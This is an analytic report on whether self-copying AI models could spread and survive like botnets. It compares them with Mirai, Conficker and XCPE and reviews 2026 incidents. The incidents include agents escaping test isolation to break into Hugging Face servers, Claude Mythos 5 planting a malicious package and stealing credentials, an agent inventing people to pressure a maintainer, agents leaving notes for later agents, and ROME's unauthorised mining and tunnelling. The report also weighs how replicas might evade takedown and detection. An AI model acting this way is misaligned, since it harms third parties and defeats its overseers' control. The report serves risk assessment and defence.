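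More recent botnets have grown very large by infecting Android TV boxes. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, the operators of a botnet called Aisuru used it to start another, Kimwolf, in October 2025. Kimwolf infected millions of TV boxes through a weakness in residential proxy services, which let customers send internet traffic through other people's homes. In January 2026 the security company Synthient published the weakness, and dozens of proxy companies fixed it. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which the U.S. Justice Department said had infected more than three million devices in total. In May, as Krebs on Security reported, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man suspected of running Kimwolf.

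The newest large case is the XCPE botnet. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes how, in November, Google and its partners took over the domains and servers that controlled it. Google expects this to cut off access to at least 10 million more compromised devices, because the botnet's customers also spread their software in other ways. Ben Brundage, Synthient's founder, thinks the estimate of 1.3 million boxes is much too low.

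| Outbreak | Infected machines | Main response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | More than 5 million in early 2011 | Control of its web domains | Nearly a million machines still infected in 2014, but without instructions |
| Mirai | About 600,000 at its peak | Patches, and probably action by internet providers | About 100,000 left three months later |
| WannaCry | More than 300,000 | Registration of one web domain | New infections largely stopped |
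| Emotet | About 1.6 million | Police control of its servers | Criminals rebuilt it within a year |
| Kimwolf | Millions | Fixes by proxy companies, legal action and an arrest | It broke into smaller pieces |
| XCPE | At least 1.3 million | Control of its domains and servers | Too early to tell |

People bought the XCPE boxes with the malicious software already installed, so the botnet's size is not evidence that it spread fast. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) says the manufacturer, Videostrong, built and ran the botnet. Seizing the servers doesn't remove the software from 1.3 million homes. If Conficker is any guide, many of those boxes will still be infected in several years, although XCPE's operators may not be able to use them.

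### Why a laboratory success rate is not the spread rate

It is tempting to put a success rate from an AI experiment into the model as b. Qwen3.6-27B left a working copy of itself in 33% of Palisade's test runs, so perhaps b is 0.33. But the 33% is a success rate per attempt against a machine that the researchers had chosen, while b is the number of new copies per day on machines that a replica has to find. The two are related roughly like this:

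b ≈ machines tried per day × share that are suitable and vulnerable × success rate against those machines

In Palisade's experiments the middle term was 1, because the researchers supplied suitable targets. Nobody knows what it would be on the internet.

Suppose a replica tries 100 machines a day and succeeds against 33% of the suitable ones, while defenders remove 5% of replicas per day.

| Share of machines that are suitable and vulnerable | b per day | Result if d = 0.05 |
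|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | Explosive growth |
| 1 in 660 | 0.05 | No growth or decline |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0033 | The population dies out |

If one machine in ten is suitable, a replica makes three copies a day. If only one in 10,000 is suitable, it takes 300 days to make one copy, and defenders will probably have removed it long before then. The laboratory result is the same in both cases. Raising the success rate from 33% to 100% would only triple b, while the share of suitable machines is unknown and could easily change b a thousandfold.

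The experiments also can't be used to estimate the removal rate, d, which was zero because nobody tried to remove the copies. Researchers could track the rise and fall in the number of devices infected with Mirai on the real internet, which reflects both spread and removal. No comparable data exist for a model that copies its own weights to new machines.

We would therefore learn more by estimating how many exposed GPU machines have known flaws than by running another experiment on deliberately vulnerable machines. Security companies already scan the internet for exposed devices, and cloud providers know which of their machines have GPUs, so they could make this estimate without running any self-replicating software.

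### How a model differs from ordinary malware

The most obvious difference between a model and an ordinary botnet program is size. The program often takes up less than a megabyte, while a model with 27 billion weights takes up 13.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits, at least 13,000 times as much. To send that model to 11,000 devices in ten minutes, as quickly as Mirai spread at first, a worm would have to move about 2 terabits per second. Mirai's attack on the internet company Dyn, one of the largest recorded at the time, reached 1.2 terabits per second, according to Herwig and colleagues. Traffic on that scale would be noticeable without special software. A replicator would have to spread much more slowly, which would give defenders more time to respond.

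Far fewer devices can also run a capable language model than can run a botnet's malware. The routers and cameras that Mirai infected cannot, and neither can a single cheap TV box. In principle, XCPE's 1.3 million boxes could form about 87,000 groups of 15, the number that Zhou and Freeman used to run Gemma, but a group would stop working if it lost any one box. If boxes dropped out as often as Hajime's devices, a group would have an even chance of losing one within 20 minutes. At the 0.39 tokens per second that Zhou and Freeman measured, it would have written about 470 tokens by then, or roughly one page. Mains-powered TV boxes may well drop out less often than Hajime's devices, but they would have to drop out much less often for a group to finish a long task.

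Replicas on GPU machines would avoid this problem, but the supply is small. An earlier invented example gave between 200 and 20,000 exposed and vulnerable GPU servers worldwide. With N = 200 and the first set of rates in this section, the population would level off at about 133 replicas, whereas Conficker could spread to millions of machines. Owners would probably also remove replicas faster, because a model keeps the machine busy and owners of expensive GPU machines tend to care how they are used.

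A model's advantage may be that it can adapt. Guan and colleagues argue that patching one flaw would not stop a worm that can find others. Suppose 10,000 machines share a flaw and 3,000 of them also have a second one. If every owner fixes the first, N falls to zero for a worm that relies on it, but only to 3,000 for a worm that can find and use the second.

Ordinary botnets gain new methods of attack, but people have to add them. The number of devices in Hajime doubled almost immediately after its operator added a new method in March 2018, and Mirai reached its peak in a similar way. A capable model might do some of this work itself, and sooner. The published evidence for this comes only from laboratory experiments, and even there about ten of the 33 Toronto machines were not compromised within a week.

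Neglected machines would help an adaptive worm because they tend to have more than one security problem. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker with GameoverZeus, a newer botnet, and found that 15% of the internet addresses with GameoverZeus also appeared in Conficker's records. Addresses can be reassigned to different machines, and comparing them day by day reduced the overlap to 6%, still far more than chance would produce.

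However, a model that adapts well enough to exploit ten different security flaws could still find no GPUs that can hold its weights. At present, the scarcity of suitable hardware probably limits a replicator more than adaptation helps it, at least outside organisations that own many GPU machines.

### What if there is no central server?

The takedowns of Conficker, Emotet and XCPE all worked by separating infected machines from the people who controlled them. The Conficker machines that survived were mostly waiting for instructions they never received. A complete replica, by contrast, would carry the model that decides what to do, so cutting it off from whoever released it, or arresting that person, would not necessarily stop it.

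Hajime shows that a botnet can work without a central server, and Herwig and colleagues conclude that such botnets are hard to contain. The Toronto worm's main runs relied on a shared pool of models, so they did not test whether the worm could do the same.

Defenders can also slow a botnet's spread or reduce the number of targets without finding a central server. Kimwolf broke into smaller pieces after proxy companies fixed the weakness it used. Much of the progress against Mirai seems to have come from patches and internet providers. Requiring a password that the manufacturer did not choose would have kept Mirai out of many devices.

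The replicas might also share weaknesses, because copies of the same model have the same weights and will tend to make the same mistakes. If defenders found a reliable way to stop one replica, it might stop the others too, much as registering one domain stopped most copies of WannaCry. This is speculative, and different harnesses or further training could make the copies less alike.

Preventing a return would be harder. Emotet came back because people could rebuild it. After Mirai's author published its code in September 2016, rival criminals began running their own versions, and researchers eventually identified 33 separate clusters of control servers and domains. An open-weight model is already public, so anyone with a suitable harness could release it again after defenders had removed every replica. Defenders would have to keep removing replicas faster than they spread for as long as someone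 might release the model again.

### Could governments shut everything down?

If ordinary takedowns failed, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three. Vermeer assumed an emergency in which an AI system had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened a catastrophe. He chose measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, with effects worldwide.

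The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings block part of the pulse. A windowless metal-sided building could weaken the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities would be especially well shielded. The pulse could also cripple the power grid that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

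The second is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- Large network companies could stop announcing routes for traffic. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and many are foreign.
- The operators of the 13 root servers, which help computers turn web names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators are American. Saved copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI system might use numerical addresses anyway.
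- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 of these exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would find another route.

All three would badly disrupt hospitals, banks and other services, and would only contain the system without removing it. In the epidemic model, an internet shutdown reduces b, the rate of spread, but does not raise d, the rate of removal. If people then cleaned up machines at the rate they removed Conficker, half the replicas would remain after 18 months. Cleanup might be even slower, because the people doing it would also have lost internet access.

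The third measure is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. One kind would copy itself widely to use up the computing power the system needed, and another would find and delete the system. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, partly because governments could run them in whole data centres while the rogue system had to find machines wherever it could. But the tools do not exist yet, and they could get out of control themselves. One precedent is Welchia, a worm released in 2003 that removed another worm called Blaster and installed the patch against it. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks too.

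Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not stop an AI system that has already spread worldwide, and that prevention is therefore especially important. This is reasonable for his scenario, but it does not show that replicas in general would be unstoppable. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centres. If a few hundred replicas depended on GPU machines, those measures would be far more useful than shutting down the internet and would do far less harm.

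He also recommends that governments and companies plan together in advance, because the measures one country can take at short notice look so poor. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acted as senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. A lack of preparation can delay the response, as it did with Conficker. Defenders first noticed it in November 2008 but did not form their joint group until late January, when it had been spreading for about two months.

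## Has a model sustained itself outside a laboratory?

A limited search of events up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of an open-weight model keeping copies of itself running without human support. AI agents attacked real machines in 2026, but breaking into a machine counts as self-replication only if the model also puts a working copy of itself there.

To confirm a case, investigators would have to find a model's weights running somewhere, show that another copy had put them there, and rule out that a person was paying the bills or restarting the process. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, commenting on Palisade's study in May 2026, knew of nobody who had done the same outside a laboratory with a locally run model. In October, ABC News reported Anthropic's warning that small models might be months away from copying themselves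 on small devices.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on very hard tasks got onto the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

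The agents controlled those servers through a small program that fetched their instructions, while the model ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's summary does not mention any agent copying weights to an outside machine, but does not explicitly rule it out.

The agents did recover from one clean-up. On July 5, after they overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked their credentials. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again through a different weakness. On July 19, agents running another model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The agents kept regaining access to systems, but they never had to keep themselves running, because OpenAI had restarted the tests and was supplying all the computing power.

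OpenAI could eventually stop them because it controlled the weights. An alert on July 19 led to the investigation. OpenAI writes that by July 23 staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and had locked the weights. On July 29, ten days after the alert, they found and shut down one more version, even though the company owned all the machines. Nobody could lock the weights of a model that people had already downloaded.

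### Malware on 15 systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open.

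In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before the site's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that machine to get further into the company's systems. The package did not contain Claude, and Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents.

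Mythos 5 also needed a phone number to open an account, and tried several ways of getting money for one. All of them failed, and it found a free alternative. This is a small piece of real-world evidence that even a very capable model can have trouble paying for things.

In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application using basic techniques. This is a rare real-world clue to how hard vulnerable machines are to find, but it is not a success rate. The model stopped when it realised that the company was real, and it had not been looking for GPUs. The incident does suggest that searching is quick. Each run involved at most about 34 hours of active work, so the model scanned more than 6,000 targets a day, compared with the 100 machines a day in the earlier invented example. (Scanning a machine takes much less time than attacking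 it.)

A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July it had mostly blamed the test set-up, but it now thinks the models were reckless and that some of them explained away evidence that the internet was real. In both accounts, the models were pursuing their assigned tasks, so the incidents are better evidence of how far a model will go to finish a task than of any wish to spread.

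### AISI's cyber test

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused. Someone else suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI stopped all the runs three days after the activity began, within an hour of its security alert, and found no resulting harm outside the test.

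About one in 12 AISI runs involved unsanctioned action, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. Neither figure is a general rate, because Anthropic's total includes a great many runs with no sign that the model reached the internet, while AISI gave its agents open internet access and a task they sometimes wrongly believed they could not solve within the rules.

Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from a security research institute, places three of the incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. But people can lose control of an agent that never copies itself, so a rating on that scale provides little evidence about replication.

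### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported the case that sounds most like a model earning money to support itself. They said an agent called ROME had mined cryptocurrency during training and opened a hidden connection to an outside machine, though nobody had asked it to do either. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic, and the researchers at first suspected an ordinary fault or break-in. They then found that the traffic coincided with times when the agent was running code.

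That is reasonable evidence that the agent's sessions produced the traffic, but much weaker evidence of why. The researchers call the behavior a side effect of training by trial and error. But they describe it in a passage about preparing training data, so it is somewhat unclear whether ROME or another model used to produce the data was responsible. No outside investigator appears to have confirmed their account.

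The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, doesn't settle whether a model has sustained itself outside a laboratory. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and its stated reason for including the case describes an unrelated lawsuit about a chatbot. Anyone who counts incidents in such a database should read the original accounts first.

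Even if the report is entirely correct, ROME mined on GPUs that Alibaba was already paying for. Nobody has reported that it spent any coins or rented a machine, so the case provides no evidence that an agent can cover its own costs.

### Which requirements did the incidents meet?

| Incident | Reached an outside machine | Ran a copy of the model there | Paid for computing | Copy spread again | Survived removal |
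|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, 41 servers | None reported | No | None reported | Regained access, but OpenAI kept the agents running |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Yes, 15 systems | No | No, and failed to get money | No | No |
| AISI's cyber test | Only online services and one isolated environment | None reported | None reported | None reported | No |
| ROME | Opened a connection to one | None reported | Mined coins, but no payment reported | None reported | Alerts recurred until researchers traced them |

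The incidents considerably strengthen the evidence for the first requirement, because nobody planted the flaws at Hugging Face. Critics of the Palisade and Toronto experiments had pointed out that the researchers planted the flaws there. The other columns are nearly empty, partly because the agents had no need to meet those requirements. Their computing was free, and an agent looking for the answer to a test gains little from installing itself elsewhere.

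The three sets of test incidents also involved closed models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills. If that lag applies here, open-weight models would match OpenAI's July agents between November 2026 and February 2027. It could take longer, because AISI compared released models and OpenAI's research model was unreleased.

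### Copying notes instead of weights

Agents in two of these incidents passed information, rather than weights, to other agents. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and discoveries through messages on an internal service. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove the material. Cleaning up after an incident like this involves removing such notes as well as stopping the agents, because later agents may use them.

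Some agents consist almost entirely of such notes. In OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, and similar frameworks, the text files that hold an agent's instructions and memory total about 50 kilobytes. The 4-bit weights of a 27-billion-parameter model are about 270,000 times as large. An ordinary home connection could upload the text files in a fiftieth of a second, and nearly any device could store them.

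An agent that relies on a company's paid model service stops when the company closes the agent's account. The company can also change how the model behaves. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Nobody can impose that harness or those instructions on a person who has downloaded an open-weight model.

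The distinction is less sharp when a company rents out access to an open-weight model. That company can still cut the agent off, but other companies may offer the same model, so the agent could continue elsewhere if it had money and another account. If it ran the weights on its own machine, it would not depend on any model provider, but it would need the memory and GPU that it could do without when copying only small files. Copying notes can therefore produce many agents with little hardware, but those agents are not replicas in the sense used here, and they are easier to stop.

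### What silence can show

The lack of confirmed cases is strong evidence against a large outbreak and weak evidence against a few quiet replicas. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that replicas are sustaining themselves somewhere. Let p be the chance that the public would have heard about them by now. After hearing nothing, the person should lower the 10% to

0.1(1 − p) ÷ [0.1(1 − p) + 0.9]

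| Chance that the public would have heard | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

The chance of detection, p, is probably high for thousands of replicas breaking into machines, because security companies look for outbreaks and have found many botnets of that size. It is also fairly high for the largest models. Jeff Watkins, the consultant, told Live Science that computing requirements made it infeasible at present for anything as powerful as Mythos to replicate itself. For a single small model on a GPU that somebody pays for, p could easily be below 10%.

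The 2026 incidents suggest that victims often miss intrusions by AI agents. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything. The January incident went unnoticed until August, even though Anthropic had a transcript of everything the model did.

Defenders can also notice an intrusion without knowing what caused it. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI first found evidence on July 20 that its own agents might be responsible. Similarly, a company that found a replica on one of its servers might delete it as ordinary malware, and the case would not be counted.

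Most of the known incidents also come from places that keep unusually good records. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had stored them. Nobody has a similar archive for open-weight models that people run on their own machines, so the absence of known open-weight cases is partly due to missing records.

The lack of reported cases also covers only a short period. Palisade published its study of self-copying models in May 2026, seven months ago. In the espionage cases Mandiant studied, the median time between break-in and discovery was 122 days, so a replica that started in September on a poorly monitored server could still be running undetected in December.
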